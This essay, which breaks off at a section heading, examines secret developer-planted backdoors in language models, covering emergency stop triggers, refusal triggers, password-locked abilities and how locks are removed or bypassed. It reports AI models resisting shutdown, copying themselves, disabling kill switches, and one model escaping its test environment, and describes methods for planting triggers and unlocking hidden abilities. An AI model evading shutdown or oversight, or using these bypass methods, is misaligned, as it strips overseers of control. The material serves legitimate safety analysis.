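# Secret backdoors kept by AI developers, as an emergency control and as a source of power

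## What a developer-held backdoor is and when it could help in an emergency

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone deliberately put there and that appears only in response to a particular input or situation. Most research on backdoors deals with outsiders who tamper with a model that other people will use. With a developer-held backdoor, the model's own maker plants the behaviour, keeps the input secret and does not tell users that the backdoor exists. The input might make the model refuse all further work, unlock an ability that is otherwise hidden, or make the model serve one person or group. A secret shutdown command appeals to people who worry about losing control of AI because it seems to offer a way to stop a model in an emergency, but it also gives the developer power over everyone who depends on the model.

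### How a trigger gets into a model

The working part of a language model is a file of numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Training sets the weights by having the model predict the next fragment of a text. A program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it, for example, to teach a model a speciality or to make it decline dangerous requests.

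A developer plants a backdoor by adding training examples in which an odd phrase, the trigger, comes just before an unusual response. If the developer keeps the trigger secret so that nobody else can use it, it serves as a key.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a simple experiment of this kind with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers took the opening of an ordinary document, added the word SUDO in angle brackets, and followed it with several hundred random word fragments. They scattered such documents through the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Adding 100 of these documents did not reliably create the backdoor, but adding 250 did at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model continued the opening of a scientific paper fluently, but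 produced a multilingual jumble when the same opening ended in SUDO.

Anthropic studied this as something an outsider might do by putting pages on the web. A developer has an easier job because it chooses the training text. The makers of *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French-English models with freely downloadable weights, deliberately planted triggers and disclosed them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the trigger in their 8-billion-weight model is a Latin phrase, nine fragments long, that switches the output from English to French. It worked in 98.9% of the makers' tests. Gaperon's triggers are not secret, but the models show that a developer can plant a phrase in the first and longest stage of training and have it still work at the end.

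Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, write the arrangement as a function with two branches. Let f(x) be the model's ordinary response to an input x, and U(x) the response that the planter wants. The altered model then gives

U(x) if x contains the trigger, and f(x) otherwise.

The developer trains in the backdoor by minimising the model's error on ordinary examples plus λ times its error on examples that contain the trigger phrase. A larger λ gives the hidden behaviour more weight in training. The ordinary examples are included to keep the model behaving normally for people who don't know the phrase, which also makes users unlikely to discover the backdoor by accident. The training needs little data or computing time. Li and colleagues used 200 examples of each kind and, for a small model, several minutes on one graphics processor.

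### Controls that users can see

Developers already have many ways to stop a model, and most of them are open, meaning that users know, or could find out, that the control exists and who operates it. A company can switch off the servers on which a model runs, although a strong model runs across many machines, so no single switch stops it. It can also revoke a customer's account or change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, which some companies publish. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which halts a single request, a session, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials that the agent needs to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes that product and OpenAI's new shutdown procedure,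 in which an automated monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make such controls compulsory for the largest providers. They would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, end or suspend a user's access, and shut the model down. Developers had no such obligation when the sponsors introduced the bill in July 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026). The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The company would then have to notify users where practicable, and could challenge the order in court.

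That last provision shows how open and hidden controls differ in practice. A customer who knows about a switch can plan for an outage, negotiate over who may use it and sue if someone misuses it. If the switch is hidden, a customer who mistakes a refusal for a malfunction won't know there is anything to appeal.

Claude used to respond to a public stop phrase that people could easily mistake for a secret key. Anthropic's documentation gave programmers a long test string that made the company's interface return a refusal, so that they could check how their software handled one. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, pointed out that anyone able to slip the string into text that Claude would read could halt it. By May 2026 Anthropic had patched the behaviour. The documentation ties these refusals to classifiers, separate programs that watch a model's output, so the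 episode is poor evidence about phrases trained into weights, but it is better evidence about how a stop phrase can reach a model. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) recounts how somebody pasted the string on the Wikipedia talk page of an automated agent, whose session then ended every time it fetched the page. That person needed only a Wikipedia account, with no access to the agent or to Anthropic.

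### The "emergency switch" proposal

The May 2024 blog post *Backdoors might be good for AI safety* makes the proposal most plainly. It argues that developers should attack their own models in advance by training "emergency switches" into them. Its example pairs a trigger that almost never occurs in normal English, the string SolidGoldMagikarp, with a line of code that ends the running program. A model trying to preserve itself might resist an order to shut down, but it could not prepare for a trained response that it did not know it had.

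Taken literally, the example would work only if the software running the model executed the line of code, because the model itself only produces text. The developer controls that software on its own servers, but a thief running a stolen copy would control it there. The developer could make the backdoor more robust by training the model to refuse or write nonsense after reading the phrase, which would not depend on the surrounding software.

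Li and colleagues argue that whether a backdoor is a threat or a safety feature depends on the intent behind it and on who governs it. One of the uses they build and test is a trigger that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They describe good triggers as typically transparent, yet in their own design the model's owner controls the trigger and it stays "invisible to end users". The trigger also goes in the system prompt, and whoever runs a copy of the model writes that prompt, so they recommend the method for settings where the system prompt stays under control. This makes it a way for a company to govern its own service. It is much weaker support for the idea that a company could use a backdoor to remotely stop a model it has lost.

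*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes a similar safeguard that doesn't depend on a secret. Developers would build an AI whose own goal is to be shut down, so that it switches itself off if it ever escapes human control. This works as a tripwire, and nobody has to send a signal. However, developers must know how to give an AI a chosen goal, whereas the emergency switch requires only a conditioned response.

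### Five situations

Whether a hidden trigger would help depends mostly on where the model is running and who controls the machine. For each situation, the table shows whether an open control already works, whether anyone can get the trigger into the running copy, and whether the other side could remove it.

| Where the model is | Does an open control work? | Can the trigger reach it? | Can the other side remove it? |
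|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Yes | Easily | No |
| On a customer's machines | Partly, through contracts, licence checks and withheld updates | Through material the model reads, or with the customer's help | Yes, if the customer can alter the weights or filter the input |
| With a thief | Hardly at all | Only through material the thief lets it read | Yes |
| Released openly | No | In some copies, never in all | Yes, and one cleaned version serves everybody |
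| Misbehaving by itself | Yes, until it copies itself elsewhere | Easily at first; later it must reach every copy | Possibly, if the model can filter or retrain its copies |

A backdoor trigger is nearly redundant when the model runs on the developer's own servers. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) points out that a provider hosting its own model controls the weights and the software that runs them, and can monitor use and change the safeguards over time. The provider can also cut off one account and leave the others running. A secret phrase would add only secrecy, letting the developer make the model fail for one customer while that customer blames an ordinary fault. It is hard to see how this would make anyone safer. The phrase also wouldn't help against a rogue employee who had seized the serving software, because that employee would control what the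 model reads and could block the phrase.

The usefulness of a backdoor is less clear when a customer, such as a bank or an army, runs a copy of the model on its own machines. The contract may oblige the customer to stop on request, and the developer can withhold updates or build in a licence check that the customer knows about. A customer willing to stop can turn the model off itself, so the hidden phrase matters only against one that refuses. This is why the idea alarms customers so much, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 centred on a fear of this sort. To use the backdoor, the developer would have to get the phrase into something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and it may have no way to do that if the model is on a sealed network. Whether the customer can remove the backdoor depends on the form in which it received the model. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence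 Tendencies in LLMs* mentions the possibility of distributing a model in a form that customers can run but cannot easily modify. A trigger in such a model would be fairly safe from retraining, though the customer could still filter the input.

The case for a hidden key is strongest when the weights have been stolen, because the thief has no account to revoke and does not run the model on the developer's servers. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, which might one day offer another way to shut down a stolen model. For now, a secret phrase built into the weights is one of the few controls that stay with the stolen file. If the thief uses the model as an agent on the open web, the developer could put the phrase in text the model might read, which is how the Wikipedia prank reached its target.

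A cautious thief, however, will keep the model offline or routinely retrain it before using it. Even a careless thief who sees the model stop after reading a certain page can infer that the phrase is on that page, find it and filter it out. A fixed phrase may therefore work only once. It will also stop every legitimate copy with the same backdoor that reads the page, unless the copy's operator already knows the phrase and filters it out. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, found a related problem with stop messages on web pages, which relied on persuasion or commands rather than a planted trigger. Every message they tried also disrupted harmless agents.

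These problems are worse for a developer that releases its model openly. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (Aremu, Baser and colleagues, 2026) notes that once a company has published the weights, it can no longer monitor requests or prevent changes. Its tests found that people with the weights could remove hidden marks that developers train into open models to reveal misuse. Thousands of strangers can also search for a stop phrase, and the first to find it can publish both the phrase and a version of the model without it. Criminals will then download the clean version, while anyone can halt the old version still running at a clinic that never updates its software. As drafted, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act seems not to cover a company that only publishes weights, because it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or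 something like it.

The remaining case, which the 2024 post was about, is a model that is itself the problem. In July 2026 an OpenAI model in testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). OpenAI has since told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the company lacked an alarm, and a secret phrase would not have helped staff who did not know they needed it. Alarms are still unreliable. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests, half of 40 simulated attacks got past the company's monitors in all ten trials. Spending on detection would probably improve safety more in this case than spending on a second way to stop the model.

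A backdoor is harder to rely on if the model escapes. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* lists copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives and disabling the kill switch among the ways a model might resist, and reports that models have already tried all three. An escaped model is much like a stolen one, except that the model itself carries out the theft. The 2024 post acknowledges most of the difficulties. The signal would have to reach every copy. With ten copies and an independent 90% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping them all is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A model that had split its weights across many machines might lose only some of them, and retraining could erase the backdoor.

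In return, the post claims a theoretical guarantee that a model could not detect the backdoor even by inspecting its own weights. This is too strong as a general claim, because the mathematics behind it concerns the hardest cases, and people have found triggers in practice. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes patterns inside models that can reveal a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports reading part of the trigger phrase from the weights of two small models, though someone who knew the method could plant a backdoor that defeats it. A model that helped write its own training code might also find the backdoor there, without inspecting its weights.

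A hidden trigger thus adds most where the developer has lost control of the copy, and there the developer can do least to deliver it. Lee and colleagues separate two ways in which a stop signal can fail: it may never arrive, or it may arrive and have no effect. For a planted trigger there is a third, since the other side may have removed the backdoor. The chance of stopping a lost copy is then roughly

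P(the phrase reaches the copy) × P(the backdoor is still there) × P(the model responds).

Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen model has a 10% chance of ever reading the trigger phrase, that half of all thieves retrain the backdoor away, and that an intact backdoor works 99% of the time. The chance that the backdoor stops the stolen model is then about 5%. Training the trigger better can raise only the 99%. A 5% chance of stopping a catastrophe might still be worth having if a hidden key had no downside, but it has a downside for the people who rely on the model without knowing that the key exists.

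Four questions therefore matter for any real system of this kind. Does the trigger work, even on a model under pressure to continue? Does it survive the retraining that a thief or an unwilling customer would attempt? Can anyone find it in the weights, or steal it from the people who keep it? And who gains power from it, since the phrase that stops a stolen copy will also stop an honest user's copy?

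## Hidden triggers trained in to make a model refuse

A stop phrase has to make the model refuse when the phrase appears, without changing the model's behavior the rest of the time. Some of the earliest good evidence on both requirements comes from a commercial problem that has little to do with runaway AI.

### Protecting a model that customers retrain

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on them, and the customer then sends requests to the altered model on the company's servers. A malicious customer can use this service to remove the model's refusals. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that did this to an OpenAI model with ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents of training.

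The company can remedy this by adding many examples of its own to the customer's file, each pairing a harmful question with a refusal. Wang and colleagues' method, now usually called BackdoorAlign, needs only a few such examples. The company puts a secret prompt, made of 150 random word fragments, in front of each of its safety examples and leaves the customer's examples as they are. This trains the model to answer harmful questions without the secret prompt and refuse them with it, so it learns to treat the prompt as a cue for refusing. The company then adds the prompt, out of the customer's sight, to every request the finished model receives.

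The experiment used Meta's Llama-2 (the version with 7 billion weights) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples, one for each category of misuse, and then asked it 275 harmful questions. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 (refuses) to 5 (complies fully). A simpler measure was the number of answers without a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot".

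| Treatment | Llama-2: harmfulness | Llama-2: not refused | GPT-3.5: harmfulness | GPT-3.5: not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.11 | 3.27% | 1.25 | 5.45% |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.68 | 94.91% | 4.86 | 75.64% |
| The same, plus 11 ordinary safety examples | 2.49 | 34.91% | 4.55 | 60.00% |
| The same, plus 11 safety examples with the secret prompt | 1.22 | 3.64% | 1.73 | 14.91% |

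The most important comparison for a hidden trigger tested a single trained copy of Llama-2 with and without the prompt. Wang and colleagues report this result only as the share of questions the model did not refuse, which was 3.64% with the prompt and 26.18% without it. Adding the same prompt to a model trained on ordinary safety examples made almost no difference (33.09% against 34.91%), so the effect came from the association the first model had learned in training, not from the random fragments themselves.

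However, the model still refused about three quarters of the harmful questions without the prompt, whereas the undefended model refused about one in twenty. Some of the refusal training had spread beyond its trigger. This is welcome in a safety filter, but in an emergency stop it would mean refusals that nobody ordered.

The method also worked in a realistic job, when the researchers hid the 100 harmful examples among 1,000 dialogues for the model to summarise. The undefended model failed to refuse 72% of the harmful questions and the defended one 10.55%, while the score for the summaries fell only from 0.48 to 0.46. A prompt written as a readable safety message left 7.27% of questions unrefused, twice as many as random fragments of about the same length. Random fragments are also harder to guess, and a customer who guessed the prompt could upload harmful examples that contain it and so break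 the link between the prompt and refusal.

BackdoorAlign is quite different from an emergency switch. The company sends the secret prompt with every request instead of holding it in reserve, and the model still answers harmless questions when the prompt is present. The company also never has to get the prompt to a copy it has lost control of. A thief who took the weights but not the prompt would have the less safe version of the model, which is the opposite of what a developer would want from an emergency switch.

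### The Backdoor4Good experiments

In March 2026 Li and colleagues expressed this technique as a general two-branch formula. It uses an activation test, A(T, x), which equals 1 if the trigger T is present in the input x and 0 if it is not. The altered model gives the planted response U(x) when A is 1 and its ordinary response f(x) when A is 0.

In conventional software, A would be a line of code that compares two pieces of text and returns the same answer every time. The trained model contains no such line, so fine-tuning has to teach the network both to recognise the trigger and to respond to it. The formula therefore describes the behaviour the developer is aiming for, and the finished model only approximates it.

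The training loss adds the error on clean examples to λ times the error on triggered ones, which teaches the model to refuse only when the trigger is present. Suppose the same harmful request appears once with the trigger and a refusal, and once without the trigger and with an ordinary answer. Always refusing would increase the error on the clean copy, and never refusing would increase it on the triggered copy. Since the two requests differ only in the trigger, the model reduces both errors by making refusal depend on it. If the developer sets λ very high, the clean examples have too little influence on training, and the model can start refusing requests in normal use.

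Both parts are averages over a small set of examples. A mistake the model makes once in ten thousand requests will probably not appear among the 200 clean examples Li and colleagues used for each task, in which case training does nothing to correct it.

Li and colleagues tested the method on four models with 7 to 13 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 2. They fine-tuned each model separately for four tasks. In the safety task, a model refused a request for an app to evade speed cameras only when the trigger was present. In the other tasks, the trigger made the model open its answer politely, state who configured it, or give a detailed medical answer instead of a general disclaimer. The last task, which the paper calls access control, closely resembles locking an ability behind a password.

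The triggers mostly worked. Li and colleagues report an average activation rate of 0.97 with the trigger and under 0.02 without it. The sixteen results in their table average slightly higher than 0.97, at about 0.985. The refusal trigger had a rate of 1.00 on all four models. The weakest result was access control on Gemma 2, at 0.82, so almost one in five triggered requests did not get the planned response.

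Li and colleagues found that as few as 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for near-perfect activation on Llama 3.1 and Qwen, and that triggers of 5 fragments worked about as well as triggers of 30. Wang and colleagues saw steady gains up to about 150 fragments. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues' 11 safety examples had to compete with 100 harmful ones, while Li and colleagues trained on balanced data with nobody working against them. A developer planting a backdoor in its own model would have conditions closer to the easier ones in Li and colleagues' study.

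The evidence that the backdoors do not harm a model's general abilities is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. They report only marginal changes on five standard tests. But every altered model scored 0.50 on one of these, RTE. Each RTE question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score the same and the test could hardly reveal any damage. On another test, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the version of Qwen with the safety trigger scored 0.86 and the version with the access-control trigger scored 0.72. The gap is sizeable for two versions that are supposed to differ only when somebody uses the trigger.

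### Later training and several triggers at once

Companies keep training their models after release, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned the altered models again and retested the triggers. Most of the backdoors survived training on general instruction-following data. Training on computer code weakened some of them, and in certain models the safety triggers appeared more sensitive to retraining than the rest. Li and colleagues take some comfort that failing triggers tended to fade rather than cause erratic behaviour. That is reasonable when a trigger only produces a polite opening, but fading is dangerous in an emergency stop because nobody notices it until the stop is needed. Nobody in these tests was trying to remove the triggers. Malicious backdoors have sometimes been much more persistent, and the difference matters when judging stolen models.

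Triggers planted in the same model can also interfere with one another. Llama 3.1 and Qwen held all four with little interference, but in Gemma 2, access control became much less reliable once the other three were present. Li and colleagues report that stronger behaviours, such as safety refusals, can override weaker ones. A developer might well want more than one trigger, say one to stop the model and another to unlock an ability for government testers. With four triggers, each present or absent, there are 16 combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,024. The developer would also have to repeat the checks after each round of training.

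### False alarms

The refusal trigger's false activation rate in these experiments was 2% on Qwen and zero on the other three models. The highest rate for any task was 4%. Even a 2% rate would cause many false activations in a service with heavy traffic.

If a service handles ten million requests a day and 2% of them set off the refusal without the trigger, the model wrongly refuses 200,000 requests a day. At 0.1%, it still wrongly refuses 10,000. If the company also uses the trigger phrase on one request that day, only one of the 10,001 refusals is intended. The key holder knows which one, but the customers and support staff don't, and the company can't explain the others without admitting that the backdoor exists.

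Agents make the problem worse because one task involves many calls to the model. If each call carries an independent 0.1% risk of a false alarm, a task of 200 calls has a chance of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

of hitting at least one. At 2% per call the chance is about 98%, and the agent would hardly ever finish. A false alarm can also outlast the request that caused it. Frichette describes how Claude's old public test string, once it was in a conversation's history, made every later request fail until the application removed it. Text that sets off a trained trigger by accident could linger in the same way.

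The 2% figure for Qwen may greatly overstate the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues drew their safety data from a collection of harmful requests, and a model may refuse a harmful request because of its original safety training rather than the backdoor. A long random phrase almost never appears by chance, so a model that responded only to the exact phrase would cause practically no false alarms. But training may have taught the model to respond to looser matches too, as the spillover in BackdoorAlign suggests can happen.

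A developer can test for this, but a small test with no failures proves little. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% confidence interval stops at the rate for which this chance is 2.5%, which gives

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For large n this is roughly 3.7 divided by n. The last column of the table applies the result to ten million requests a day.

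| Tests with no false alarm | Highest plausible rate | False alarms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 1,700,000 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 360,000 |
| 176 | 2.1% | 210,000 |
| 3,700 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 37 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) showed agents notices asking them to slow down or take note, and none wrongly withdrew in 176 trials. Munirathinam takes unusual care to report, alongside the zero, an upper limit of 2.1% on the true rate. Li and colleagues do not say how many prompts lie behind their own zeros, so readers cannot tell whether "0.00" rules out a rate of 5% or of 0.05%.

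Thirty-seven million tests is about four days of this imaginary service's traffic, so a large developer could run a copy of the altered model on past requests and compare its refusals with those of the unaltered one. A university group or a suspicious customer could not easily do the same. The developer would also need to test near misses, such as the trigger with one fragment changed or half of it quoted in a document, because random traffic will almost never contain them.

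### When a backdoor is beneficial

Despite these difficulties, there is a decent case that a planted trigger can do good. Li and colleagues point out that it switches one behaviour without altering the rest, and gives a more predictable result than general safety training. It can also help an owner prove where a model came from. If a rival's product answers a secret question with the owner's attribution line, the rival has probably copied the model. BackdoorAlign is an even stronger example, because it solves a problem that customers cause and protects people who never use the model.

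*Fool's Gold* (2026) applies the idea to openly released models, where a stop phrase is least useful. The developer trains the model in advance to give plausible but wrong answers to dangerous questions if someone strips out its refusals. The tampering triggers the hidden behaviour, so nobody has to enter a phrase into copies running on other people's computers. The attacker cannot tell which answers are wrong, and testing them in a field like weapons chemistry takes time and money. The trap might keep much of its value even if the developer announced it, since a model known to give some wrong answers is a poor guide to anything dangerous. But a researcher who had removed the refusals for a legitimate reason could get the same wrong answers.

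Good and bad backdoors can work the same way. They differ in the behaviour that the planter chooses and in whether anyone else can check it. *TrapVLA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), for example, starts from the same two-part loss to make robots fail on cue in ways that resemble ordinary mistakes.

Li and colleagues call good triggers transparent and their mechanism auditable, yet they hide their own triggers from end users and count stealthiness among the method's strengths. An audit would need tools that list the triggers in a model, compare them with those the owner has declared and catch any that nobody authorised. Li and colleagues leave those tools to future research. For now only the owner can audit its trigger, so everyone else has to rely on what the owner tells them.

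The beneficial examples don't need that much secrecy. BackdoorAlign works only if customers don't know the 150 fragments in its secret prompt, but it works just as well if they know that such a prompt exists. An owner using an attribution trigger can likewise announce that its models carry one. These experiments therefore support keeping a trigger phrase secret, but not hiding the existence of a backdoor from the people who depend on the model.

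### Refusing a request and stopping an agent

An emergency stop would have to halt an agent that is already working, perhaps hours into a task. No study found so far tests a trained-in trigger that does this. The BackdoorAlign and Backdoor4Good experiments test how models answer questions, and Li and colleagues list agents among the topics for later study.

These results may not carry over to stopping a runaway agent. In both sets of experiments the trigger sits in the system prompt, before the conversation begins. A stop phrase sent to a runaway agent would arrive in a web page or a file, after a long stretch of work, and models often give little weight to text from those sources. Munirathinam added a plainly worded order to halt to the output of a command an agent had just run. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both fairly old models, never mentioned the order in 20 trials and carried on. When the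 same order arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the order in the command output, so the weakness varies a great deal between models.

Newer models obey stop requests more often. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests at different points in recorded programming tasks and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models had a tool for checking a digital signature, which only the genuine operator can produce but anyone can verify. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Some models confirmed from the signature that the order was genuine and kept working, often to finish the task.

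Without the signature tool, Qwen's failure rate on those tasks rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also planted forged stop orders in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 forgeries, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none. A model that readily obeys unsigned orders tends to be easy for a stranger to stop, while a suspicious model may ignore its real operator.

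A model trained to respond to a secret phrase would respond only to someone who knew it, but the phrase is much weaker proof of identity than a signature because anyone who reads it can copy it. An operator can sign each order separately, naming the agent and the time, so reading one order doesn't help an outsider forge the next. The phrase's advantage is that it needs no checking software, which someone who stole the model would leave out.

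A trained response might also avoid the reluctance that these experiments found. *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that a model weighs any instruction, however firmly phrased, against other considerations. Training could in principle make the model respond automatically, without weighing anything. This hope is reasonable, and the perfect scores for refusal triggers give it some support, but those models had no half-finished task competing with the trigger.

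Even a reliable refusal may not stop an agent, because the program that turns the model's text into actions can try again. Anthropic advised programmers in its documentation to remove or change the offending turn after a refusal and then continue. This is sensible for a customer-service bot, but if an agent had just refused because of a trigger on a web page, following the advice would delete the page from the conversation and set the agent going again.

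Where the operator controls the program, the emergency stop is therefore better placed there than in the model. Munirathinam wrote an interceptor that scans everything the agent's tools return and ends the session as soon as it finds the halt order. It worked in all 120 trials across six models. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to stop on the same task, they did so in 28 of 120 trials. The interceptor's perfect score is as expected, because it is ordinary software that compares text, and the trained model has no such mechanism.

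A proper test of a trained trigger would put the phrase into tool output early, midway and late in a long task, and count the actions the agent takes afterwards. It would also check the state in which the agent leaves its work. Munirathinam's standard lets an agent complete the smallest step needed to reach a safe state before it stops. A test that only counted actions would record a successful stop if a model started producing nonsense halfway through moving a hospital's patient records, even though half the records would be left in each place.

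## Abilities locked behind a password

A stop phrase is useful only if it reaches the model while the model is doing harm. Developers can also keep a dangerous or valuable ability off by default and use a password to turn it on. Someone who steals the weights but not the password then starts with the weaker model, and nobody has to get a signal to the stolen copy. If the developer loses the password, the ability stays off, which is a safer failure than a stop phrase that has stopped working without anyone noticing. *Locket* (2025), which describes a system for locking individual features of a model, also mentions charging customers to unlock them.

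### Building a lock and breaking it

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built password-locked models to find out whether safety testers could uncover abilities that a model has but does not show. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform the task well. A reasonable prompt may ask for a professional translator's work, for example, but may not include a French-English dictionary. The ability is hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that works.

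To make a lock, they collected answers to the same problems from a strong model and a much weaker one. They then trained the strong model on two kinds of example, where x is a problem:

x → the weak model's answer

password + x + password → the strong model's answer

The model answers as well as it can when given the password and otherwise imitates a weaker model, including its mistakes. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four fifths of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, which taught the model not to unlock for just any odd phrase. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate a model with 1 billion.

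The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning the model on correct answers. For programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

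One example cannot teach a model to program, so the skill must have survived the locking. The example only made the model use it without the password. Examples from one subject also usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. If a developer gives chemists one password and programmers another, the two groups' access may therefore be much less separate than the developer expects.

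Fine-tuning recovered less of the hidden ability when the examples were poor. Training on answers from Llama 7B, an older model with 7 billion weights, raised the locked model above Llama 7B's own level but often left it far below the level it reached with the password. Fine-tuning also unlocked small models that the researchers had locked from the start of training, rather than afterwards, but this took two to four times as many examples.

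Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no correct examples. The model attempts problems, a checker marks the attempts, and training reinforces the successes. This recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one so weak that it failed to find good solutions to reinforce. One of their methods made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all. If each attempt had, say, a one in 100,000 chance of being right, the chance of seeing even one success would be

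1 − 0.99999³²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 27%.

A lock can resist this kind of search even when the locked model can still do part of the task. *Password-locked models*, an earlier blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models that, without the password, correctly added as many as six numbers but ignored any after the sixth. Reinforcement learning barely improved their accuracy in any of four runs, although longer training might have worked, according to the post.

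### Keys for authorised users

Researchers have also proposed locks for everyday use. A model that refuses every question about prescription drugs is unhelpful to a doctor, so *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives qualified users a key to the restricted knowledge. The key is ten random word fragments in the system prompt. *SudoLM* trains the model on both a full answer and a refusal to the same restricted question, favoring the full answer when the key is present and the refusal otherwise.

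A company that fine-tunes a model on another firm's servers reaches it through an account credential, which an employee might leak. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a password to the model itself. Su and colleagues put a wake phrase, "Hey! SylphicMind!", in front of 90% of the training questions. They left the phrase off the other 10% and changed the answers to those questions to "Sorry, I don't know." Someone with the leaked credential but not the phrase should get only that reply.

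The table compares each locked model with a model that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same subject.

| System and model | Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Locked model, with key | Locked model, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SudoLM, Llama 2 7B | Medical answers, graded by GPT-4 | 82.2 | 84.1 | Refuses |
| SudoLM, Llama 3 8B | Medical answers, graded by GPT-4 | 91.8 | 92.5 | Refuses |
| Identity Lock, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, accuracy | 69.6% | 68.5% | Answers 0.7% of questions |
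| Identity Lock, Mistral 7B | Multiple choice, accuracy | 52.9% | 49.7% | Answers 3.7% of questions |
| Identity Lock, GPT-4o mini | Multiple choice, accuracy | 70% | 77% | Answers 1% of questions |

Authorised users lose little in most of these tests. The locks leak more than the table suggests, however. GPT-4o mini answered 19% of medical dialogue questions without the wake phrase. (Su and colleagues define this measure as the share of correct answers, but it reaches 100% for models with about 70% accuracy, so it must count any answer that isn't a refusal.)

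SudoLM has a similar weakness in its second test, which restricted facts about invented authors. Liu and colleagues report the result without the key only as "Refusal", but their other figures suggest that the models sometimes answered. The test had 400 restricted questions and 3,600 open ones, and the baseline scores match those counts only if the restricted questions were asked both with and without the key. If so, the precision and recall figures imply that, without the key, Llama 3 answered about 43 of the 400 restricted questions (11%) and Llama 2 7B about 69 (17%). The same calculation for Llama 3's medical test gives only 0.5%.

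Liu and colleagues also tried 30 wrong keys made of random fragments. The models refused every time, and the paper concludes that only an exact match will unlock them. That conclusion is too strong, because random strings are weak evidence about near misses. When Su and colleagues used the ordinary word "Vivid" as a wake word, the synonym "Bright" worked on 99.8% of questions and the unrelated word "Echo" on 17%. The invented name "SylphicMind" was much safer, but "EtherealMind" still worked in its place almost every time. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) likewise reports that misspelt passwords, and some plainly wrong ones, reopened a lock. Blocking the password and normalising the spelling did not fix the problem.

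A long random key seems to be decent protection against a stranger who can only send prompts, and some designers claim no more than that. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) describes a lock with separate keys for different roles. The paper assumes an attacker who can send any prompt but does not control the server, and it calls the lock "access control, not cryptographic secrecy".

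A company that controls the server has little need for the model to check passwords, because an ordinary program can compare the key exactly before passing on the request. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) reports that companies already give users different levels of access without changing the weights, through filters, identity checks and restricted releases. A password check trained into the model matters more if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without those outside controls.

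### Opening a lock with the weights

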